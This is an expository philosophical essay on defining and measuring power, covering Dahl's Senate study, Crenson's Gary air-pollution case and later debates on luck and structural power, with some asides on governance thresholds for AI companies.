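# Can Power Be Defined Independently of the Agent Who Holds It?

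## What "independent of the holder" can mean

Power is the ability to bring things about, including effects on other people. Social scientists, political philosophers and, more recently, researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error) have tried to define it exactly. They disagree about how much a definition must depend on facts about the holder, meaning the person, group, office or AI system that has the power. The disagreement matters to anyone writing a rule that applies once an AI company or an AI system has become too powerful, because they can look up some facts about a holder but can only guess at others.

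Suppose Ana and Ben work in the same building, and each has a key to the archive on the second floor. Ana cannot walk, and the stairs are the only way up. Ben can walk but will never want to go in. If we count only keys, they have equal power to enter, and if we count only who actually goes in, neither has any. Most people would probably say that Ben has the power and Ana does not, since Ben could go in if he wanted to. They would change their minds about Ana if the landlord put in a lift, though nothing about Ana herself would be different.

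The answers differ because they draw on different facts, of which there are five:

1. What the holder wants. Ben's lack of interest belongs here. Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects", and Steven Lukes, in *Power* (2005), notes that an ability of this kind could concern what someone actually intends or what that person might intend. Ben has no power to enter on the narrower reading and plenty on the wider one.
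2. How well the holder acts, and what it knows. Ben may have forgotten which door the key fits, or may never manage to turn a stiff lock.
3. What options its position gives. The key is an option for Ben, and the missing lift takes one away from Ana.
4. How others would respond. A guard might wave Ben through and stop Ana, or a colleague might go up and fetch whatever Ana needs.
5. Where the holder begins and ends. If Ana has an assistant who does whatever she asks, Ana alone cannot enter the archive, but Ana and the assistant, taken as one holder, can. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, gives the case of a worker who is very weak in bargaining over a wage and whose bargaining power shoots up inside a union.

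A definition of power is agent-relative if the amount of power depends on facts about one specified agent, such as its goals, skill or options. So "independent of the holder" is incomplete unless it specifies which facts the definition ignores. For example, counting keys ignores what Ana and Ben want and whether they can climb stairs, but it still requires knowing whose keys are whose.

An agent's options also depend on how many situations one considers. Lukes distinguishes what an agent can do in its actual circumstances from what it can do across a range of ordinary circumstances. Ana can get into nearly any archive with level access, but she can't get into this one. The two kinds of ability can even move in opposite directions as obstacles grow. An agent can do the most here and now when nothing is in its way, while its wider ability shows in how large an obstacle it could overcome.

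### Power to and power over

Ben's ability to enter the archive is an example of "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes. If Ben could also lock Ana in a room, he would have "power over" her, the ability to affect what other agents do or suffer. Lukes finds the same distinction in Spinoza's Latin, where *potentia* is the power of a thing to exist and act, and *potestas* is the power a person has over someone subject to them.

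Theorists have long disputed whether "power over" is a kind of "power to". Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, argues that anyone with power over another person must be able to bring something about, but that being able to throw a rock twenty metres does not give a person power over anybody. Lukes argued in 1974 that talk of "power to" hides the conflict that makes power worth studying, but he later came to a view similar to Braham's. According to *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different concepts and that a single account of both is a mistake. Braham's argument looks right but incomplete. Power over someone often involves that person's reactions, which the power to enter an empty room does not. If Ben gets a file out of Ana by threatening to lock her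 in, his success depends on how she takes the threat.

Some cases of power, though, don't work through other people's reactions. The philosopher Rainer Forst restricts power to influence over other people's reasons, so on his view a dictator who throws a dissident into prison has more likely lost power over the dissident. Gilabert objects that a threat of prison works only on someone who believes the dictator can carry it out, and that being able to carry it out is already a power. This objection seems hard to answer, and it is why the definition should include "suffer" as well as "do".

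Theorists also disagree about whether power must be intentional. The political scientist Keith Dowding limits what he calls social power to the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that owners of capital constrain elected politicians just by doing their ordinary business, with no political aim. From here on, "power over" is used in a sense that requires no such aim.

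### Having power, using it and owning things

Ben never goes into the archive. To conclude that he lacks the power to enter because he never uses it is what the political philosopher Peter Morriss named the exercise fallacy, which confuses having a power with using it. Braham, in a chapter written with the economist Manfred Holler, compares power with the solubility of salt. A grain of salt is soluble even if nobody ever drops it in water. Similarly, the US Congress has the power to override a veto with a two-thirds majority, even under a president who never vetoes anything.

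Lukes is referring to political scientists who identified the powerful by looking at who won disputes. A record of wins is evidence of power, but it can mislead, and it exists only after the power has been used. Morriss grants that people praise or blame someone for what they did or failed to do, not for what they could have done. That approach suits a court, but a rule meant to prevent harm has to consider what someone could do.

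The opposite mistake starts from the key. Morriss's vehicle fallacy is to take power for the thing that goes into operation when someone uses it, such as money, weapons or status. Ana has a key and cannot get in. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq and, as Lukes observes, found that this was not the same as having power. (The diagnosis of both errors goes back to the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who thought that Hume had reduced powers to their exercise and Descartes had reduced them to their vehicles.)

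Dowding's *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) argues that counting resources is not a fallacy if the count is relational, because what money can do depends on how much everyone else has. Similarly, Ben's archive key lets him control who reads the files while it is the only copy, but not once everyone in the building has one. Relational counts are easier to defend but harder to make, since assessing one holder's resources requires finding out what the others hold. They still leave out whether Ana can climb the stairs, unless that ability counts as a resource too.

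### Game forms and games

Game theorists can leave out what players want by using a game form, which consists of the rules that specify who can do what and which outcome follows. A game form becomes a game when the players' preferences over the outcomes are added. Gibbard (1973) used game forms to prove a theorem about voting in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and defined a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes", where a utility is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Formally, a game form has four parts: a set of players *N*, a set of available actions *A<sub>i</sub>* for each player *i*, a set of possible outcomes *X*, and a function *π* that assigns one outcome to every combination of actions.

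Here is a small one. Ben has his key, and a guard inside the archive can bolt the door.

| | The guard leaves the door unbolted | The guard bolts the door |
|---|---|---|
| Ben tries the key | Ben gets in | Ben stays out |
| Ben keeps away | Ben stays out | Ben stays out |

The table shows that the guard can keep Ben out whatever Ben does, that Ben can stay out whatever the guard does, and that neither can get Ben in without the other's cooperation. It shows this without specifying what they want, but we would need to know that to predict what will happen. If Ben wants to go in, he will end up inside when the guard likes company but not when the guard dislikes him, and the table is the same in both cases. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, recommends game forms over games for describing constitutions, electoral systems and other institutions whose rules can stay in place while the people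 under them and their wishes change.

Braham and Holler go further and claim that a player's power lies only in the game form. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. Robinson cannot stand Wagner, but they argue that it would be absurd to call him *unable* to watch the opera when he is only unwilling. Their opponents, who want measures of voting power to take preferences into account, answer that a move no rational player would ever make gives a player no real power.

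Robinson's aversion might be so strong that he could not choose the opera under any circumstances. Braham and Holler reply that, in that case, watching the opera was never among his available actions, and he is in a different game form from a Robinson who merely finds Wagner dull. This reply is consistent, but it reintroduces some facts about a holder's mind as facts about the holder's options. Someone also has to decide how strong an aversion must be before it removes an option.

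### State, action, policy, goal and reward

Reinforcement learning has terms for much of this. An agent acts, step by step, in an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that in a board game these are the position and the move. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts in each state. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, even if that means getting less at the next step.

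*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The two states are a high battery and a low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. One policy is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low", and a riskier one is "always search".

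Most of the five facts correspond clearly to parts of this description. The reward represents what the robot wants, the policy determines how well it acts, and its options are the actions available in each state. How others respond is implicit in the environment, since waiting earns a reward only if people in the office bring cans.

The boundary between the agent and its environment still has to be set. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside it, so a robot's motors and a person's muscles usually belong to the environment. They add that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes. A driver's actions might be presses on the pedals, the turning force on the tyres, twitches of the leg muscles, or choices of where to go. Someone assessing an AI model can similarly treat the agent as the trained network alone, or as the network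 together with its tools, its accounts and the staff who carry out its suggestions.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves recharging off the can-collecting robot's list of actions when the battery is high, because recharging then would always be foolish. This does no harm when the aim is to find the best policy, but it causes a problem for measuring power. As in the example of Robinson and the opera, an option has been removed on the ground that no sensible robot would take it.

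### Four tests for a threshold

A governance threshold is a level that, once reached, triggers a legal duty or a company safeguard. Suppose the landlord of Ana and Ben's building, worried about thefts, requires anyone with three or more keys to sign a register. How good is that threshold?

It does well on one test, whether someone can measure it before harm occurs. The landlord can count keys today, whereas a rule that took effect after the first theft would come too late to protect the stolen files.

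A threshold should also apply equally to every holder. Three keys count the same whether a cleaner or a director holds them. But if a cleaning firm gives one key to each of its twenty staff, the landlord must decide whether this is one holder with twenty keys or twenty holders who are each well below the threshold.

A threshold should also be hard to evade, and the same gap makes this rule easy to get around. Ben could get off the register by leaving his third key with a cousin, and he would still have access to all the same rooms.

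Finally, a threshold should track the ability that people fear. The landlord's rule does this poorly, because someone with three keys to broom cupboards has to sign, while a master key that opens everything counts as only one key. No refinement of the count removes the need for judgement. As Lukes says of any attempt to add up an agent's powers, someone has to decide which outcomes matter, since a judge's power to pass a death sentence is far more significant than the power to move a little air, which everyone who speaks has.

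The landlord could try to measure the real danger more accurately by interviewing every keyholder about their plans and their skill with locks. That might track the feared ability better if the answers were honest, but a thief would lie. The interviews would also be slow, and their results would depend on who conducted them.

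## Power in the US Senate: Dahl's measure of changed behaviour

The landlord could also ignore the keyholders' plans and look at what other people do differently because of the keyholders. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl used this idea to measure power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have made them do it. A policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where most cars go straight does have power over the drivers, because they would not have turned without him. Dahl proposes that A's power over B is the extent to which A can make B do things that B "would not otherwise do".

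This is a definition of "power over". Dahl confines it to relations among people, but A and B can be individuals, groups, offices or governments.

### The professor and the student

Dahl turns the definition into a number with an example from his own job. A student called Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. Then Dahl threatens to fail Jones unless he reads the book, and the chance goes up to 99 in 100. The amount of power, which Dahl calls *M* after the German word *Macht*, is the difference between two probabilities:

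*M* = P(Jones reads, given the threat) − P(Jones reads, given no threat) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

*M* is 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never otherwise do, and 0 when A's act makes no difference. It can also be negative. If Dahl's son went swimming every time Dahl asked him to stay home and mow the lawn, and would otherwise have stayed home, *M* would be −1. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, notes that A can exploit this kind of spite by ordering the opposite of what A wants.

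Dahl thinks we learn very little from "the President has power over Congress" until someone specifies four things. The *base* is the president's resources, such as patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. This is close to what Morriss calls the vehicle of power, and Dahl agrees that it has no effect until someone uses it. The *means* is what the president does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The *scope* is the set of responses that the president can affect, and the *amount* is *M* for a given means and scope. For example, if the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and 0.1 without one, the amount is 0.3.

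*M* depends heavily on the means used. The same professor has an *M* of 0 by asking and 0.98 by threatening, so an observer who had seen only polite requests would conclude that he was powerless. The social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, whose definition Riker compares with Dahl's, measures A's power by the strongest act available to A. That seems better for a rule about what a holder could do, but someone has to list everything the holder might try.

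### Why some holders can't be ranked

Dahl can almost always get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave for New York. The New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl says the question of who has more power has no answer unless we are ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. They differ in the number of people, the scope and the change in probability, and he knows of no valid way to combine these into one scale.

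Dahl's measure, *M*, can rank two holders of power if both are influencing the same people on the same issue. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will back federal aid to education. Nothing Dahl does will change that, but the majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, might raise it to 0.8, so Johnson has more power over those senators on that issue. However, persuading 49 undergraduates to support federal aid is not equivalent to persuading 49 senators. Whoever makes the comparison has to decide which people and which issues count as alike, and Dahl holds that only the purpose of the research can settle this.

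A regulator would face the same problem with an AI company that has many users. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a paper on power and AI, observes that very little power over any individual may still be significant power over the group. If an assistant made each of 100 million people 1 percentage point more likely to buy a product, Dahl's *M* would be only 0.01 for each of them, but about a million more people would buy it. Dahl deliberately leaves open whether the assistant's power would be greater than the professor's power over Jones.

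### Ranking 34 senators

Dahl, James March and David Nasatir tried the idea on the US Senate in a 1956 paper, which Dahl summarises. They ranked the 34 senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 by their influence over the Senate, with separate rankings for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy.

Ideally they would have known whether each senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. Call the Senate's probability of passing the bill in these three cases *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>. A senator's power as a supporter is *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>3</sub>, and as an opponent it is *p*<sub>3</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>. Adding the two gives

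*M*\* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>3</sub>) + (*p*<sub>3</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>

The "does nothing" case cancels out, which is convenient because roll calls record only votes for and against, and nobody keeps a systematic record of what senators do before a vote. The researchers therefore treated each senator's final vote as a sign of what the senator had been working for.

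The researchers then compared senators in pairs, looking at how the Senate voted when the two disagreed. If, for example, the Senate passed 60% of the foreign-policy measures that Walter George supported and William Knowland opposed, but only 40% of those that Knowland supported and George opposed, George would rank above Knowland. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes.

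Dahl sorts the senators into high, medium and low influence in each area. Counting the names in each group gives this table:

| | High on tax | Medium on tax | Low on tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on foreign policy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium on foreign policy | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Low on foreign policy | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Only George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the top group on both foreign policy and taxes. Warren Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but was close to the bottom on taxes, while Pat McCarran came last on foreign policy and seventh on taxes. A single ranking of "powerful senators" would not have shown these differences.

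Dahl found the results roughly consistent with existing beliefs about the Senate. For example, five of the six senators with at least five years on the Finance Committee were in the top group on taxes. That is mildly reassuring, but a ranking of who usually ends up on the winning side might look much the same.

### Chameleons and satellites

A senator who never takes a position in advance could guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If the guesses were always right, the Senate would pass everything this senator voted for and defeat everything else, which would put the senator at the top of the ranking. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. In this case, the Senate has power over the senator, but not the other way around.

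Suppose Hoey was a satellite who always followed George, and George really was the most powerful man in the Senate, as nearly every seasoned observer believed. Hoey would then rank as high as George without influencing anyone. Dahl stresses that he has no evidence that Hoey followed George in this way, and Hoey in fact ranked below George in both areas. Comparing the two men directly wouldn't solve the problem, because the method relies on votes where they disagreed and there would be none.

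For both chameleons and satellites, Dahl's solution is to count their votes as "doing nothing", leave them out, and estimate *M*\* only from bills that a senator actually worked for or against. This is fine in theory, but it requires observing senators before the vote, and the researchers had turned to roll calls precisely because they couldn't do that. By using final votes, the study also gave up Dahl's requirement that A act before B responds. He illustrated that requirement with a company president whose new policies the officers always obey, although the head of sales turns out to have suggested every one of them.

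MacRae and Price (1959) replied in the same journal with *Scale Positions and "Power" in the Senate*, stressing how hard it is to define power in a way that researchers can apply. Dahl had largely conceded this. His paper ends with a dialogue in which one speaker wants to drop the general concept and keep only the things people can measure. The other answers that the concept at least lets researchers see what is wrong with each measure. We can tell that the chameleon's score is a mistake only because we have some idea of what the score should measure. The second speaker seems right to me about research, though the argument would be little help to a company that had just crossed a legal threshold.

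### Facts about A and facts about B

The formula contains nothing about A's goals. Someone has to choose which response to count, but Dahl says that *M* itself is independent of A's intent. According to Gilabert, Forst also refers to what B would otherwise not have done, but he requires the effect to match A's intentions.

Lukes complained that Dahl's 1957 concept is broad enough to include accidental influence. Baldwin reads Dahl differently in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, answering that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. That is true in ordinary English, but it doesn't fit Dahl's formula well, because *M* still measures an effect when the son in Dahl's example goes swimming against his father's wishes.

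By contrast, the formula requires a lot of information about B. Dahl can't both threaten Jones and leave him alone over the same holiday, so at least one of the two probabilities has to come from other occasions or other students. An AI company is in a better position than Dahl because it can show a recommendation to a random half of its users, withhold it from the rest and compare what they do, without asking what the system or the company wants. A regulator with access to the product could do the same. But the result would cover only the recommendation tested, and the company could choose a mild one.

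A change in what B would "otherwise" do can also change *M*. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person advised by an AI that can only talk. The person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman takes ε to be the "extent" in Dahl's definition. Suppose a driver follows an assistant's directions 60% of the time and, left alone, would take the motorway half the time. When the assistant recommends the motorway, the driver takes it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so *M* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the driver never took the motorway unprompted, *M* would be 0.6, even though the driver relies on the assistant equally in both cases.

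After a year of following directions, the driver may be unable to find the way alone. Oberman continues to compare the person with how they behaved when the assistant arrived, but acknowledges that unassisted skill fades with disuse. An experiment run today would use today's driver as the baseline and miss the lost skill. Anyone setting a threshold based on *M* would therefore have to specify whether B is the driver when the assistant arrived or the driver today.

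### What power costs

Suppose another professor gets Jones to read the book by paying him $1,000, and the probabilities are again 0.99 and 0.01. *M* is 0.98 for both professors, although the second has spent $1,000. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Measurement of Social Power, Opportunity Costs, and the Theory of Two-Person Bargaining Games* (1962), argued that a measure of power should include not only the change in behaviour but also the cost to A of acquiring or using the power and the cost to B of refusing. He called the second cost the strength of A's power. If Jones needs the course to graduate, the threat is stronger than the payment, and it would probably still work if the book were three times as long.

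Dahl welcomed the amendment, calling it "a highly important addition" in *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of politics in New Haven. Baldwin, who quotes the remark, complains that later writers on power mostly ignored costs. Riker left them out because he thought they did not affect the basic theory. The amendment keeps the formula for *M*, but an observer must also find out what else A could have done and how much A values it, because the cost of using power depends on both. The full measure is therefore more agent-relative than *M* alone.

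Jones might also be able to hurt the professor, for instance by complaining to the dean. Harsanyi proposed a separate measure of strength for cases where both sides can apply pressure.

### Several holders at once

Dahl's formula compares one A with one B at a time. Riker imagines three voters who have equal influence over the outcome and none over one another. *M* is therefore zero for every pair, even though the three together decide the outcome. Dahl's Senate study avoids this problem by treating the whole Senate as B. Measures of a seat's voting power start from the rules for combining votes.

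Gatlen Culp has more recently tried to extend the formula to several controllers, with measures for what one controller adds, for two controllers working against each other and for coalitions. The work came out of a six-day research sprint, and Culp warns that it is partly abandoned and may contain incorrect statements or proofs, so it is best treated as a list of problems. One problem is that the formula gives no way to decide who counts as a controller. In Dahl's company example, it could be the president, the head of sales or the two together.

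Dahl's measure can also miss power when there is only one professor and one student. Suppose the professor has a reputation for failing people who skip the holiday reading, and Jones reads the book although the professor has said nothing to him. The probability that Jones reads it without a threat is now 0.99, so *M* for the threat falls to roughly zero, although the professor has no less power over him than before. According to Baldwin, Dahl revised his definition in 1976, following his former student Jack Nagel, to make A's preferences the source of the change in B's behaviour. This makes it easier to count power that works without any intervention, but an observer now has to know what the professor wants.

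## Air pollution in Gary, Indiana: power without action

A reputation like the professor's can affect a whole city. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, and both once had very dirty air. East Chicago adopted rules to clean it up in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to explain why Gary took longer in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), and Lukes uses it as the main example for his own theory of power.

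Gary and East Chicago were equally polluted and had similar populations, so neither factor explains the thirteen-year delay. But U.S. Steel had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it passed its rules.

### How a company can matter by keeping quiet

For a long time, according to Crenson, nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution because people anticipated how U.S. Steel would react. When activists did raise it, they couldn't get the company to take a side. One activist remembered executives who would agree that the pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head". He or she thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally reached the city's agenda largely because of the threat of state or federal action. Even then, Crenson argues, the company influenced the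 rules without doing anything, presumably because the people drafting them had a good idea of what it would accept.

Comparing two cities can't show whether the company or the party caused the delay, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about pollution. A strong party usually made it less likely to become an issue too, because party machines trade in specific favours and clean air benefits everyone. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, which Crenson attributed to the party's wish to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with a reputation for power, so if the pattern held there, the party should have shortened the delay. That makes U.S. Steel the likelier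 cause.

One weakness of this evidence is that a reputation for power is only what people believe about industry. Leaders might see that their city has no pollution rules and conclude that industry must be strong.

### What Dahl's formula registers

Dahl could have measured some of the pressure that companies in this part of Indiana put on officials. In 1969 Carl Weigand, an acting chief of air pollution control, complained that a company sometimes only had to phone a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move its operation. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) reports that pollution policies would then go unenforced. A phone call is an act, so an observer can compare what officials do with and without it.

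U.S. Steel mostly made no such move, so Dahl's *M* doesn't capture its influence, just as it didn't capture the professor's reputation. If the activist was right about the value of a fight, *M* could even be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gary's council leaves smoke alone in a given year with probability 0.95 if the company says nothing, but only 0.85 if it openly objects to regulation. *M* for objecting would be −0.10, so the company would have negative power by Dahl's measure even though it gets its way by keeping quiet.

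To find U.S. Steel's influence, we have to compare Gary with an imaginary Gary in which the company had a weaker position. East Chicago is the closest real example. The result could still be a difference between two probabilities, but that difference would no longer be the effect of an act. We would also have to decide whether the imaginary Gary had, for example, five smaller mills, or no mills and therefore no smoke to regulate.

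Another option is to count inaction as an exercise of power. Lukes and Haglund think a holder can exercise power by doing nothing, as the United States did when the Bush administration declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They add the condition that the holder could feasibly have acted and could be responsible for not acting. This is reasonable, but it means an observer has to judge responsibility before measuring anything.

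### Issues that never reach the agenda

Dahl's *Who Governs?* had a similar gap. Dahl counted who had successfully proposed or vetoed policies in New Haven and found different winners on different issues. He concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman among the politically active, but his count would not include a group whose complaint never became a proposal.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in "The Two Faces of Power" (1962). They argued that people also exercise power when they confine decisions to safe issues. Their later book, *Power and Poverty* (1970), uses the term *nondecision* for a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. In Baltimore, for example, the mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces on poverty, which kept black residents'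 demands from becoming politically threatening.

Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, replied that infinitely many things fail to happen in a city and that outsiders shouldn't pick which ones matter. Bachrach and Baratz met this objection by requiring a grievance. It can be covert, meaning that it has not entered the political system, but an investigator must be able to find it. If there is no conflict, open or hidden, we have to presume that people accept the way things are. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that only a philosopher could say whether such a consensus was genuine.

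An investigator could apply this test in Gary without knowing U.S. Steel's goals. The investigator would only need to find the activists, ask what they had demanded and trace what happened to each demand. The test works well for the years when executives humored activists. It works less well for earlier periods when nobody complained, or if the company never made a decision about smoke, because even a nondecision is a decision.

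### What people in Gary would have wanted

Lukes objected in 1974 that the most effective use of power may be to stop grievances from forming. People may have no complaint because someone has shaped what they want, or because they can't imagine an alternative. He called this the third dimension of power, after success in open disputes and control of the agenda. His definition covered all three: A exercises power over B by having an effect on B that goes against B's interests.

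Lukes takes B's interests to be what B would choose under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power, because A may have influenced what B actually wants. Anyone using the definition therefore has to show what B would have wanted or done if A had behaved differently, and how A prevented it. Raymond Wolfinger, another critic of Bachrach and Baratz, saw a problem with claims of this kind. If people don't act as our theory of their interests predicts, we can't tell whether someone is exercising power over them or the theory is wrong.

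Lukes thinks that Gary largely escapes this problem because hardly anyone would choose to breathe poison, and similar people in neighboring East Chicago acted against pollution. But his argument depends heavily on the assumption that clean air would not have meant unemployment. Residents of a one-company town might have had good reason to fear for their jobs, and might have stayed silent even with full information. East Chicago's action doesn't rule this out, because the city had several steel companies and would have lost less if one had left. U.S. Steel might still have had power over Gary, but by making clean air a threat to residents' jobs rather than by changing what they wanted.

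In a harder case, Lukes asks whether people at the bottom of the Indian caste system accepted it. He suggests looking at what people do when pressure lifts or a way out appears, and notes that Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. He concedes that such evidence is never conclusive. It would also be of limited use to a regulator, who might have to wait years for it.

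The 1974 account also depends on facts about A. A must have been able to act differently and, if A didn't know the consequences, must have been able to find them out. Lukes says that a drug company exercises power over the people it unknowingly poisons if its scientists could have discovered the danger. But cigarette companies did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. This distinction makes sense for assigning blame, but the smokers were in just as much danger.

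In the 2005 edition, Lukes called his old definition a mistake. It defined power by its exercise, which is the exercise fallacy. It also covered only domination, although an agent can also be powerful by advancing other people's interests. And it treated each party as having a single set of interests. His new definition of power is an agent's ability to bring about significant effects by furthering its own interests or by affecting those of others, for better or worse. This fits Gary better, since U.S. Steel polluted the air but also paid wages. An observer can now call the company powerful without showing that it harmed the residents overall, but still has to decide which effects are significant.

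### Powerful or just lucky?

The political philosopher Brian Barry would ask whether U.S. Steel had power at all. He defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. If Gary would leave smoke alone with probability 0.90 when the company did nothing and 0.95 when it lobbied, the company's luck would be 0.90 and its decisiveness 0.05. Barry holds that power depends on how much opposition an actor could overcome. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

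Keith Dowding adds that luck can be systematic. He argues that, because of how society is structured, capitalists regularly get what they want without acting. To tell whether they are also powerful, we should see whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. He warns against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that whenever some people are powerless, others must be stopping them from achieving their aims.

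This warning is useful, but Dowding's test gives a mixed result in Gary. The city passed rules once other levels of government threatened to step in, which suggests that the company had been relying on luck. But the company still influenced what the rules said. The test also requires a challenge, and Gary had no serious one for years.

Lukes and Haglund reply that positions look like luck only when viewed at a single moment. Over a longer period, they argue, people's choices create and maintain these positions, and actors don't gain reputations for power by accident. U.S. Steel, for example, built Gary. This explains how the company got its position, but leaves open whether benefiting from it in 1955 was an instance of power.

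### The godfather who says nothing

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political theorist Abizadeh (2025) answers that question with a different test. A mafia godfather has henchmen who guess what he wants and do it without a word from him. They find out that a police officer is building a case against him, and they kill the officer before the godfather has heard of the threat. The godfather has done nothing, but it would be strange to call him merely lucky, because he is so powerful that he doesn't have to act.

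On this account, the welcome test distinguishes power from luck. It has two versions. After the event, we ask whether the agent favoured the outcome. Before it, we ask whether the outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it. The godfather passes both, since his henchmen would have left the officer alone if they had thought he wanted that. By contrast, someone connected to a water system that needs no maintenance benefits systematically, because they will get clean water for life, but they have no power over what comes out of the tap, because they would still get water if they preferred another drink.

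Abizadeh's agential power also requires that the outcome come about through the agent's intentional actions, and that the agent's reasons for acting be suitably linked to favouring the outcome. Abizadeh drops both conditions for "elicitory" power, which works without intentional action. Structural power is the elicitory power an agent has because of its position in a social structure.

The henchmen might simply fear revenge, in which case the godfather's power would still come from something he would do. Abizadeh answers this objection with two variations on the story. In one, the godfather is a figurehead who can't punish anyone, and his men follow his wishes to coordinate against rival gangs. In the other, he is bedridden, the rivals are gone, and his men serve him out of habit. Outcomes still depend on what he wants in both versions, so the objection fails.

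The example closest to Gary is a capitalist who owns a giant corporation and would move it if taxes rose. The government knows corporations do this, so it keeps taxes low even though the owner has threatened no one. Similarly, U.S. Steel had power over the smoke issue if Gary would have regulated smoke earlier with the company's support, but was lucky if the council would have ignored smoke anyway.

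The answer is probably yes, given how closely people in Gary attended to the company's likely reactions. But Crenson mainly compares cities where industry had a stronger or weaker reputation for power, and this test requires comparing cities where industry wanted different things. An investigator could look for a dominant employer that supported regulation, or one that changed its mind, and see whether the city followed. That would be slow, but it wouldn't require access to anyone's private plans.

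Abizadeh's most controversial example is a small business owner who can't leave town for family reasons. Hundreds of other owners can leave, so the government keeps taxes low for all small businesses. Abizadeh holds that the owner who is stuck has structural power too, even though his preferences have no effect. If small businesses came to need educated workers and so preferred higher taxes that paid for schools, the government would raise taxes, and the stuck owner would again get what he wanted.

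This is much less convincing than the godfather case. If the stuck owner alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. They follow his preferences only if we change everyone else's at the same time. Abizadeh replies that the owners' preferences change together because the owners occupy similar positions in the economy. That may be so, but then whether the stuck owner is powerful or lucky depends on which preferences we vary together, and there is no obvious way to decide that. The problem is much smaller for a single dominant company such as U.S. Steel.

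### Boundaries that nobody holds

In all these accounts, someone or something has the power. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks that power can also lie in the laws, norms and institutions that limit what people can do, even if nobody holds it. She defends this view in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a dialogue whose title comes from a scene in *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for bulldozing his home. The tractor driver blames the bank, which takes its orders from the East, and then says that maybe there is nobody to shoot.

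Hayward's main example is housing in American cities. From the New Deal until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes. It favoured racially segregated neighbourhoods, and less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. Identifiable officials had power over black families at that stage. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, but white homeowners still had property values to protect, and local governments still controlled zoning and spent their taxes on their own residents. Most people wouldn't blame a family for moving to a suburb for better schools, yet such choices, made within these boundaries, continue to limit where poor and black families can live. Hayward calls this power because people created the limits and could change them.

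Lukes replies that power belongs to agents who could have acted otherwise. To the extent that officials could make housing fairer, they have power, and the rest of the explanation is structural. He worries that talk of powerful structures helps people avoid responsibility, as when politicians blamed "the system" for the government's response to Hurricane Katrina. Hayward accepts that this can happen, but points out that if power always requires a culprit, people can defend an unfair arrangement by showing that nobody intended it.

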